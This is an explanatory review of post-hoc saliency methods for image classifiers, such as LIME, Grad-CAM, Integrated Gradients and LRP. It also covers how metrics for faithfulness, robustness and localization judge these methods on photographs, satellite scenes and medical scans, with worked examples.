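# How Reliable Saliency Maps and LIME Are on Photographs, Satellite Scenes and Medical Scans

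## What post-hoc explanation methods compute

A saliency map scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to a classifier's output, and usually appears as a heat map over the original image. Radiologists see these maps when an AI tool marks the part of a scan behind its prediction, and researchers who classify satellite scenes use them to check what a network relies on. Saliency maps are post-hoc explanations, meaning that they come from methods applied to a model after training.

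Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* that most of these methods were first developed for everyday photographs. A finding about a method on photographs may not hold on a satellite scene or an X-ray, partly because every method has settings based on assumptions about images.

### Scores, feature maps and gradients

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one number, a score, for each class it knows. The standard version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs, has 1,000 classes, according to the textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. A network trained on it therefore returns 1,000 scores, and its answer is the class with the highest one. A final step called softmax usually turns the scores $S_c$ into probabilities that add up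 to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{S_k}}$$

A classifier's probability for "dog" can rise simply because its score for "cat" fell. For that reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred to use the raw scores. Other methods explain the probability, so two maps of the same prediction may explain different numbers.

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small learned filters across the output of the layer before, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each position. A rectifier (ReLU) then sets negative numbers to zero, and pooling shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest number in each neighbourhood. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013)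 describes a network in which a 224 by 224 pixel image becomes 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 after the first layer, and 256 maps of 6 by 6 after the last convolutional layer. Filters in the second layer respond to corners and edges, those in the fourth to features such as dog faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects. The remaining layers combine information from all positions to produce the scores.

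The gradient of a score is a list of slopes, one per pixel value. Each slope is the rate at which the score would change if that value alone changed by a tiny amount. Backpropagation, also used to train the network, computes the whole list in one backward pass.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Some models are readable as they stand. A linear model computes

$$S_c = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

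and the term $w_i x_i$ simply is the contribution of input $i$, as *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* sets out. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, give a medical case: a model that predicts tumour grade from the area of the cell nuclei, the count of dividing cells and the density of glands. A pathologist can follow that calculation directly. A post-hoc explanation is a second calculation about the first, and the second can misdescribe the first.

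A model with a simple form can still be hard to read. A linear model on a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 weights, and Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, observe that nobody can comprehend a prediction to which even hundreds of features contribute. Readable models need few inputs that are meaningful to people. According to the review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), the old belief that making a model readable makes it less accurate is increasingly contested. The same review notes that many of the AI tools now in radiology are complex black boxes, so post-hoc methods dominate in practice. Those methods try in different ways to recover for a deep network the one number per input that a linear model provides directly.

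### Covering a patch: occlusion

The most direct method hides part of the image and measures how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball".

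Written out, the method computes for each patch $\Omega$ the fall in the output for class $c$,

$$\Delta s_c(\Omega) = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\Omega \to \alpha})$$

where $x_{\Omega \to \alpha}$ is the image with the value $\alpha$ in every pixel of the patch. The importance of a pixel is the average fall over all patches that cover it.

The value $\alpha$ is the baseline value. A network requires a number in every pixel, so one can only replace part of an image, not remove it. Grey and black are common choices. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills the patch with random pixels. Each choice assumes that the fill is neutral, but whether it is depends on the kind of image. Klotz and colleagues note that a value of zero has no physical meaning in a thermal satellite band. Innani and colleagues warn that a solid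 colour on a scanned tissue slide produces something that is not tissue. The network then receives an image unlike any in its training data, so the change in its output reflects both the lost evidence and the unfamiliar patch.

Patch size is the other setting. A small patch gives a fine map but works only if the evidence fits underneath it. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate the problem with a two-input network whose score is the sum of its inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, replacing either one with 0 leaves the score at 1, so occlusion credits neither input, although together they account for the whole score. A patch that covers both inputs lowers the score to 0. Real images often contain this kind of redundancy, such as two eyes or a field that fills half the frame.

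### Switching regions on and off: LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, to work on any classifier, since it needs only inputs and outputs. It hides many regions at once, in random combinations, and fits a linear model to the results. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the steps of the standard image version:

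1. An algorithm cuts the image into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels, often around 100 of them.
2. LIME makes new images (1,000 by default) by tossing a fair coin for each superpixel. Heads keeps it; tails replaces it with its own mean colour.
3. The classifier scores every new image.
4. Each new image receives a weight according to its closeness to the original.
5. A weighted linear regression predicts the classifier's output from the on/off pattern. The coefficient of a superpixel is its importance, and the display usually highlights the five with the largest positive coefficients.

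If $z_i$ is the on/off pattern of sample $i$, with a constant term included, and $\pi_i$ its weight, step 5 finds the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \pi_i \left(f(x_i) - \beta^\top z_i\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert\beta\rVert^2, \qquad \pi_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t_i})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is the share of superpixels that are off, $\lambda$ sets a small penalty on large coefficients, and the bandwidth $\nu$ controls how fast the weight drops. At the default $\nu = 0.25$, a sample has a weight of about 0.5 when half its superpixels are off and about 0.02 when nine tenths are off.

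LIME's coefficients depend on the segmentation, the replacement colour and the number of samples. LIME gives each superpixel a single coefficient, so it cannot pick out anything smaller, and a shape that is cut into several superpixels has its credit split among them. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that responds only when an entire shape is visible. If the shape lies in one superpixel, the coefficient is about 1, but if it spans three, each of the three coefficients is about a quarter. The replacement colour is again a baseline value. If each superpixel is filled with its own mean colour rather than black, a patch of clear sky hardly changes, so its coefficient can be near zero even if the classifier depends on the sky. The number of samples matters because the superpixels to replace are chosen at random, so two runs on one image can give different coefficients.

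Whatever its settings, LIME assumes that regions contribute separately and that their effects roughly add up. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a case where this assumption fails. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of superpixels explains the label, because the tone covers the whole image.

### Plain gradients and SmoothGrad

Gradient methods open up the network instead of editing the image. Simonyan and colleagues started from the linear model, where the size of a weight shows how much a pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. Their map takes, for each pixel, the largest slope over the colour channels $k$, ignoring the sign:

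$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}}\right|$$

There is no patch size or baseline value to choose here, but the user still decides how to draw the map, and this can change it considerably. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that dropping the sign of each value gave clearer maps for ImageNet photographs, where an object may be lighter or darker than its background. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. They also capped extreme values at the 99th percentile, because a few outliers can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

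The assumption is that the score's response to a tiny change in an input shows how important that input is. This fails in the two-input network when both inputs are 1, because the score is flat there and both slopes are zero.

Raw gradient maps also look noisy, with scattered bright pixels that correspond to nothing a person would pick out. Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that the slopes fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a human. SmoothGrad averages the fluctuations away. It adds random noise to the image $n$ times, computes a gradient map for each copy, and takes the mean:

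$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

For SmoothGrad, Smilkov and colleagues suggest a noise level $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and they saw little change beyond 50 samples. They chose these numbers by eye, on photographs, and noted that the best noise level varies from image to image. The method assumes that the network treats a noisy copy as the same picture. But *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the noise pushes some pixels beyond the permitted range, so some copies are not valid pictures. It is also unclear whether the scattered pixels in the unsmoothed map are noise, and Smilkov and colleagues allow that these pixels may faithfully describe what the network does.

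### Integrated Gradients

Flat stretches are the problem that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, set out to solve. Their remedy is to collect gradients along the whole way from a baseline image $x'$ to the actual image $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + a(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

With a black baseline, the points along the path are darkened copies of the photograph, from fully black to normal. In the two-input network, with a baseline of zero, both slopes are 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each input receives 0.5. These two values add up to the total rise in the score. This property, called completeness, holds in general, so the values over all pixels of an image sum to $F(x) - F(x')$.

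In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral, and completeness provides a check on whether there are enough steps. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that the straight path is the only one that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims have since appeared, and they argue for uniqueness from other axioms.

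The main choice is the baseline image. The original advice is to pick an image that gets a near-zero score and carries no signal, which for object photographs means a black image. But the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so any pixel that equals the baseline gets exactly zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that when a method multiplies gradients by pixel values, its map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. A dark finding on an X-ray would lose credit in the same way, because a black baseline treats darkness as the absence of signal.

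### Grad-CAM: weighting the feature maps

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works with feature maps and leaves the pixels alone. It computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map $A^k$ in a chosen layer, and averages over the $Z$ cells of each map to get a single weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

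It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and keeps only the positive part:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The user chooses which layer Grad-CAM uses. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to object parts and its maps keep a spatial layout, which later layers lose. In the networks they used, the map is only 14 by 14 cells, so on a 224-pixel image each cell covers a block 16 pixels wide. Software then stretches the map into the smooth blob that people see. This resolution may be enough to locate a cat, but it is too coarse to pinpoint a lesion a few pixels across.

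Grad-CAM also assumes that a pattern counts equally wherever it occurs in the image, since it gives each feature map a single weight. It drops negative values in the weighted sum on the assumption that evidence against the class belongs to other objects and is of no interest. According to the original paper, negative areas probably show other categories, which makes sense for a photograph of a cat beside a dog.

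### Passing the score back: LRP and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treats the class score as a quantity to hand out. The output neuron starts with the full score as its relevance. Each neuron $j$ then passes its relevance $R_j$ down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

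$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of the lower neuron, $w_{ij}$ the weight of the connection, and $z_j$ the total input to the upper neuron. The procedure repeats down to the pixels. The relevance in each layer should add up to the score, a principle called conservation.

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by nearly zero, but it also absorbs some relevance. It has no agreed value. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses 0.001, and *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses 1. The formula above is one of several rules. The gamma rule favours positive contributions, and the alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative ones separately. Users often mix rules, as the histopathology study did with the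 epsilon rule for the final layer and alpha-beta for the convolutional ones. According to *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), the main weakness of the modified rules is that users have to retune or recombine them for each dataset. A rule that favours positive evidence suits images whose class depends on something being present, but it is harder to justify when the class depends on something being absent.

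DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network on the image and on a reference image, then divides the difference between the two outputs, $\Delta t$, among the inputs so that their contributions add up to $\Delta t$. For a neuron with one input, its Rescale rule replaces the slope with the ratio of actual changes, $\Delta y / \Delta x$, and multiplies these ratios through the layers as backpropagation multiplies slopes. In the two-input network with a reference of zero, the sum moves from 0 to 2 and the score from 0 to 1, so the ratio is one half and each input again receives 0.5. The reference image serves as the baseline value, and Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing it by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits, they used an image of all zeros, the colour of the background.

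Basic layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) implicitly uses zero as its reference, because it is equivalent to gradient times input, up to scale, according to an earlier proof cited by Shrikumar and colleagues. It therefore assigns zero relevance to both inputs of the small network.

Sundararajan and colleagues raise a different objection to LRP and DeepLIFT. Both methods depend on a network's internal structure, so two networks that return identical scores for every possible image can still receive different maps. This is clearly a fault if the map should describe the function the network computes, but less clearly so if it should describe the particular network.

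### Why the maps need not agree

The small network makes it easy to put the methods side by side. Grad-CAM is missing because there are no feature maps.

| Method and setting | What the number measures | Credit to each input |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one input at a time | Effect of removal | 0 |
| Occlusion, both inputs together | Effect of removal | 1 |
| LIME, all samples weighted equally | Average effect of removal | 0.5 |
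| LIME, default closeness weights | Effect of removal near the full image | about 0.001 |
| Plain gradient | Sensitivity to a tiny change | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, 15 per cent noise | Average sensitivity nearby | about 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | Share of the score | 0.5 |
| LRP, basic rule | Share of the score | 0 |
| DeepLIFT from zero, Rescale rule | Share of the score | 0.5 |

The two LIME rows differ because the default weights give almost no influence to the only sample with a lower score, the one in which both inputs are off.

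These methods mostly agree on a linear model. Removing an input, integrating its gradient and applying DeepLIFT all give $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ if they use the same baseline $x'$, and Garreau and Mardaoui derive a matching result for LIME, summed over each superpixel. The plain gradient gives $w_i$, which measures how sensitive the output is to an input rather than how much that input contributes relative to the baseline. Deep networks are nonlinear, so the results also depend on how far from the image a method probes and in which direction.

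Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the mathematics in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and likewise conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They want authors to report the baseline, sampling scheme and propagation rule with every map. That seems right, because two maps of the same image can conflict without either method having failed. Judging which map is wrong requires first specifying the quantity wanted.

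## How interpretability and reliability are defined and scored

Two comparisons of explanation methods on satellite images reached opposite conclusions about Grad-CAM's reliability. In *Evaluating explainable artificial intelligence methods for multi-label deep learning classification tasks*, Kakogeorgiou and Karantzalos (2021) tested ten methods on networks that assign several labels to a scene and found Occlusion, Grad-CAM and LIME the "most interpretable and reliable". In *Explainable Analysis of Deep Learning Methods for SAR Image Classification*, Su, Cui and colleagues (2022) tested eight methods on radar images of Chinese cities and ranked Grad-CAM last for reliability.

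The images and the networks differ, which may explain some of the conflict. But Su and colleagues also defined "reliable" narrowly, to mean that the map barely changes when the image changes slightly. On this measure, where lower is better, Occlusion scored about 0.02 and Grad-CAM at least 0.45. Even if this result held on every kind of image, it would not show whether the map reflects what the network used.

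### What the two words can mean

Su and colleagues also scored how simple each map was by the size of its image file. Occlusion's maps took up about 4 kilobytes, while those of five other methods took up between 24 and 53 kilobytes. The researchers suggest that occlusion's coarser maps may be easier for people to understand. But they made these maps by moving a 15-pixel window across the image 5 pixels at a time, which can only produce a coarse map, so the small file size reflects that setting as much as the method.

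People may call a map interpretable because it is simple, because it agrees with an expert, or because it helps someone do a task, such as spotting a faulty classifier. None of these implies the others. For example, a small bright spot on the edge of a tissue slide is a very simple map, but no pathologist would accept the slide's edge as evidence of cancer. A formula can measure simplicity, and it can measure agreement once an expert has marked the image. Testing whether a map helps requires people, and Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, warn that users tend to overestimate how well they understand a model.

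Innani and colleagues define interpretability more strictly in their 2026 proposal for computational pathology, the computer analysis of scanned tissue. They call a model interpretable if a pathologist can follow its reasoning from its structure or its normal output, with no added explanation. Their tumour-grading model, which uses three measurements, meets this definition through its structure. A network that outlines every cell nucleus meets it through its output, because a pathologist can check the outlines. Saliency maps, including Grad-CAM heat maps, don't make a model interpretable in this sense because they are added explanations. Innani and colleagues class Grad-CAM heat maps under explainability, which they define as faithful and suitable evidence supplied alongside the output.

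The same proposal distinguishes causal validity from causability. A map has causal validity if the feature it highlights influences the model's prediction. Researchers can test this by covering the highlighted tumour region and checking that the prediction gets worse. An explanation has causability if it gives a pathologist a clinically meaningful understanding. Researchers can test this by comparing the map with established criteria, such as the Gleason system for grading prostate cancer. A map can pass either test and fail the other.

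"Reliable" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that a map is faithful to the model, robust to small changes in the image, or dependent on what the network has learned. It can also mean that the map stays the same when the network is retrained (repeatability) or when a network of another design is trained (reproducibility). Faithfulness can conflict with repeatability, because if two training runs produce networks that rely on different evidence, faithful maps of the two should differ.

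Fresz and colleagues add a definition of reliability from psychological testing, where a reliable test gives consistent results and a valid test measures what it should. They apply it to the metrics used to score explanation methods. A reliable metric should rank the methods in the same order on most images, but it can still measure the wrong thing.

### Faithfulness against plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models, gives the usual definitions. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Its example is a system with an extra component that is trained on human-written justifications and writes one for each decision. The text will sound right, but it is not guaranteed to describe how the system reached the decision. The paper calls it dangerous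 to conflate the two properties, because a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since people will believe it.

An implausible map can be valuable. Suppose a map of a tissue slide highlights a pen mark. The map looks wrong to a pathologist, but if the network did rely on the pen mark, the pathologist needs to see that. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) even says that implausible explanations are the really useful ones, and advises against using plausibility as the only measure.

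Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, argue that plausibility is as important as faithfulness and that explanations which are not strictly faithful can still give users insight. They scored maps against records of where people looked. One of their datasets covers 284 photographs of Mexican buildings, which volunteers viewed to identify the architectural style. A close match shows that the map resembles human attention, but it is weak evidence about the network, because the network may distinguish the styles by details that people ignore.

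### Scoring faithfulness

Most faithfulness metrics change the image and watch the score. A deletion curve removes regions from most to least important according to the map, and records the class score $f$ after each removal. If $x_k$ is the image with the top $k$ regions removed, the deletion score is the mean height of the curve:

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} f(x_k)$$

A lower value is better for a deletion curve, since removing the most important regions first should make the score fall early. An insertion curve starts from an empty image and restores the most important regions first, so a higher value is better. Klotz and colleagues use a version of deletion called IROF (Iterative Removal of Features), which removes whole segments and divides each score by the original score.

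In a simple example, an image has four regions, A, B, C and D, and a class score of 0.9. Removing A lowers the score by 0.4, B by 0.3, C by 0.1 and D by 0, regardless of which other regions are missing. An explanation method gives the regions attributions of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Removing them from highest to lowest attribution gives scores of 0.9 (before any removal), 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.36. The reverse order gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.64. No order gives a mean below 0.36, so the map gets the best possible score on this metric.

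Correlation metrics also use the sizes of the attributions. They remove various sets of regions $V$ and correlate the total attribution of each set with the drop in the score:

$$\text{Correlation} = \text{corr}_V\Big(\sum_{i\in V}\Phi_i(x),\; f(x)-f(x_{\setminus V})\Big)$$

Here $\Phi_i$ is the attribution of region $i$, and $x_{\setminus V}$ is the image without the regions in $V$. Removing one region at a time in the example gives a correlation of 0.97. The correlation is below 1 because A's attribution is twice B's, but removing A lowers the model's output by only a third more than removing B does.

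A third metric, infidelity, treats each attribution as a prediction of the drop and averages the squared errors. The map predicts a drop of 0.6 for A, where the true drop is 0.4, and its predictions for the other three regions match the true drops, so its infidelity is 0.01. Multiplying every attribution by ten leaves the deletion and correlation scores unchanged but raises infidelity to almost 10. All three metrics are called faithfulness.

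Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that several pairs of these metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the metrics they discuss are comprehensiveness, the drop in the score after removing the highlighted features, and sufficiency, the drop after keeping only those features. These two can disagree sharply on the two-input network with the capped score. Suppose both inputs are 1 and an explanation highlights the first. Removing that input does not change the score, so comprehensiveness is zero, which suggests that the input does not matter. Keeping only that input does not lower the score either, so sufficiency is perfect.

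Shanklin and colleagues sort eight faithfulness metrics into three groups. The first group tests whether the attributions predict or track changes in the model's score. The second tests whether disturbing the highlighted features lowers or changes the score. The third tests whether the highlighted features are enough to keep the score high, or whether changing the other features leaves it unchanged. They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, because a heat map could be a ranking of regions, a forecast of score changes or a selection of what is needed. The user has to choose one of these meanings, and the choice should depend on what the explanation is for. This approach is more convincing than searching for the one correct metric, at least for metrics that probe a fixed model by altering its input.

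These metrics have the same baseline problem as occlusion and LIME because they also have to fill in whatever they remove. A deletion metric also favors an occlusion map that uses the same patches and fill, since both measure the effect of the same edit. One alternative is to remove the important pixels from every training image and retrain the network. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* criticizes this approach because it tests a different network from the one in use.

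### Scoring robustness

Robustness metrics add a small disturbance $\delta$ to the image, small enough that the prediction stays about the same, and measure how far the map moves. Klotz and colleagues use two of them. Average sensitivity takes the mean movement over many disturbances, relative to the size of the image, and the local Lipschitz estimate takes the worst ratio of movement to disturbance:

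$$\text{AS} = \text{avg}_{\delta}\,\frac{\lVert\Phi(x)-\Phi(x+\delta)\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}, \qquad \text{LLE} = \max_{\delta}\,\frac{\lVert\Phi(x)-\Phi(x+\delta)\rVert_2}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}$$

Lower scores are better for both. If noise of length 0.05 changes the attributions in the example from 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 to 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, the map moves by 0.14 and the ratio is 2.8. Max-Sensitivity, the metric in the radar study, takes the largest movement without dividing it by the length of the noise. All three metrics grow with the scale of the attributions, so comparing methods means little unless the researcher first puts the maps on a common scale.

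Noise added to test a map should resemble the noise the sensor produces. Klotz and colleagues note that radar images contain speckle, which multiplies the signal, while noise in multispectral images usually adds to it. The wrong kind of noise can make the image unlike the training data, and the map may then change because the network behaves erratically on it.

The larger weakness is that a map can be stable because it doesn't depend on the model. A method that returned the same map for every image would get a perfect stability score. Ayyar and colleagues report a milder case with two versions of their method for vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. One version returns the same map whichever class is being explained, while the other's map depends on the class. On the building photographs, the class-specific version did better on deletion (0.28 against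 0.32) and matched human gaze more closely, but its Lipschitz score was twice as bad (3.6 against 1.8). Judging reliability by stability alone would therefore favour the version that ignores the class.

### Scoring dependence on the model

Randomization tests catch this fault by changing something that ought to matter. The random logit test compares the map for the predicted class, $y$, with the map for another class, $y'$. It uses SSIM, a standard measure of the similarity of two images, and a lower value is better:

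$$\text{RL} = \text{SSIM}\big(\Phi(x, f, y),\, \Phi(x, f, y')\big)$$

A method that ignores the class gets a value of 1, the worst possible. Another family of tests replaces the learned weights with random ones. The version in Klotz and colleagues measures how much more disordered the map becomes as a result:

$$\text{MPRT} = \frac{\xi(\Phi(x, f_R)) - \xi(\Phi(x, f))}{\xi(\Phi(x, f))}$$

Here $f_R$ is the network with random weights, and $\xi$ is the entropy of the map's histogram, which is low when most pixels have similar values and high when the values are widely spread. A higher result is better, on the assumption that a network that has learned nothing should produce a map with higher entropy.

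A method can fail the random logit test even when its maps are correct. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* points out that a standard photograph classifier runs nearly the same computation for every class, and only the last layer turns the features it detects into separate scores. Similar maps for two classes may then be correct. Passing is also limited evidence, because a map may change completely with the model's weights and still highlight the wrong pixels both times. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) treats sensitivity to the weights as a necessary condition for faithfulness and leaves the other conditions to other tests.

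### Scoring complexity

Complexity metrics use nothing except the values in the map. The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, measures how unequally a map distributes its attribution. With non-negative attributions in increasing order, $\Phi_{(1)}$ to $\Phi_{(D)}$, it is

$$\text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{D}(2j-D-1)\,\Phi_{(j)}}{D\sum_{j=1}^{D}\Phi_{(j)}}$$

An even map has a Gini index of 0, and the index approaches 1 as a few pixels out of many take everything. Entropy runs the other way. If $p_j$ is the share of the total attribution that falls on pixel $j$, then

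$$\text{Entropy} = -\sum_{j} p_j \ln p_j$$

and a lower value means a more concentrated map. The map in the example has a Gini index of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.90. Four equal attributions would give 0 and 1.39.

A higher Gini index means a more concentrated map, which is usually taken to be easier to understand. This suits photographs in which a few distinctive parts identify an object, but it can fail on aerial scenes. Klotz and colleagues show an aerial image in which forest covers nearly everything. Occlusion highlights the forest evenly and scores 0.08, while LRP highlights one small patch and scores 0.47. A viewer can understand the even map at once, whereas the compact map wrongly suggests that only one patch of the forest matters.

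### Scoring localization

Localization metrics compare the map with a mask $G$, the set of pixels that someone has marked as relevant. Top-$K$ intersection is the share of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels, $T_K$, that lie inside the mask. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of all positive attribution that falls inside it:

$$\text{TKI} = \frac{|T_K \cap G|}{K}, \qquad \text{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{i\in G}\Phi_i}{\sum_{i}\Phi_i}$$

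If an expert marks B and C as the relevant regions in the example, the map scores only 0.5 on top-2 intersection because its top two regions are A and B, even though it has the best possible deletion score. The table compares this map with one that ranks the regions in reverse order and one that follows the expert.

| Map | Attributions to A, B, C, D | Deletion (lower is better) | Correlation | Gini | Top-2 intersection | Mass accuracy |
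|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Backwards | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.64 | −0.97 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Plausible | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4, 0 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The localization metrics and the Gini index cannot distinguish the faithful map from the backwards one. The expert's mask covers half the image, so a map of random numbers would also average 0.5 on both localization metrics. If the mask covered the entire image, every map would score 1. A localization score therefore means little without a random-map control, which shows the score expected by chance for a mask of the same size.

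A simpler metric, the pointing game, checks only whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* reports that always pointing at the centre of the image scores well on this metric.

### How the choice of threshold biases overlap

The most familiar localization metric, intersection over union (IoU), needs one more decision. A heat map has continuous values and a mask is yes or no, so the user rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, picks a threshold $\tau$, and keeps the set $M_\tau$ of pixels above it:

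$$\text{IoU}(\tau) = \frac{|M_\tau \cap G|}{|M_\tau \cup G|}$$

Rescaling changes the values of the faithful map in the example to 1, 0.5, 0.17 and 0. A threshold of 0.1 keeps A, B and C, which gives an overlap of 0.67 with B and C. A threshold of 0.3 keeps only A and B, and the overlap falls to 0.33. A threshold of 0.7 keeps only A, and the overlap is 0.

Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured this effect on 500 close-up photographs of skin lesions, 167 of them melanomas, each with a mask of the lesion. Aksoy fine-tuned a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, to recognise melanoma. She then computed the overlap for seven methods at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, and used the area under the curve as a score that does not depend on a single threshold. Five of the methods appear below. XRAI is a variant of Integrated Gradients that scores whole regions.

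| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | Area, 0.05 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME ranks fourth at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, although its score doesn't change. Aksoy attributes the constant score to LIME's superpixels. LIME's maps appear to have been binary, since its area equals 0.157 times the width of the range, 0.9. The other maps fade gradually, so they lose pixels as the threshold rises.

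Aksoy's headline claim that threshold choice can alter rankings by over 200 percentage points is misleading. The figure comes from plain Integrated Gradients, whose area score is 33 per cent below its overlap score at a threshold of 0.3 and 203 per cent above its overlap score at 0.7. These percentages compare two kinds of score, and the method ranks last at all three thresholds. The real evidence of bias is that methods higher in the table change rank.

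On photographs the effect seems to vary. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) tested a new method, related to Grad-CAM, that draws compact maps, using thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. On the full PASCAL VOC set, a standard collection of photographs in which the marked objects cover 44 per cent of the image, broad maps scored best at every threshold. In a second comparison, the compact maps scored best at 0.3 and 0.5 but below two broader types of map at 0.7. The size of the target can therefore matter as much as the threshold. Scores also differed with target size in Aksoy's study, where Grad-CAM's area score was 0.046 on small lesions and 0.171 on large ones.

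Researchers have proposed several ways round the choice:

- *Winsor-CAM* (2025) uses Otsu's method, which picks a threshold for each map by finding the value that best separates its bright pixels from its dark ones.
- *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) keeps exactly as many of the highest values as the true region contains, so every method has to highlight the same amount.
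- *Attention IoU* (2025) generalises the overlap formula to continuous values, so it needs no threshold.

Selecting as many top-ranked pixels as the true region contains seems the fairest way to compare methods, because the result depends only on how each method ranks the pixels, not on how it spreads its values. Aksoy's area score depends on that spread because it averages over thresholds on the rescaled map.

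### Why there is usually no ground truth

A mask of a lesion shows where the lesion is, which may not be where the network found its evidence. Nobody can list the pixels that a deep network actually used, and if anyone could, post-hoc explanations would be unnecessary. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* therefore advises researchers not to claim that explanations of deep networks are faithful until someone solves this problem. That seems too strict, since researchers can still claim that a map passed a specified deletion test, but the paper is right that they should not call a map faithful without qualification. In practice, researchers use substitutes for the missing list of pixels.

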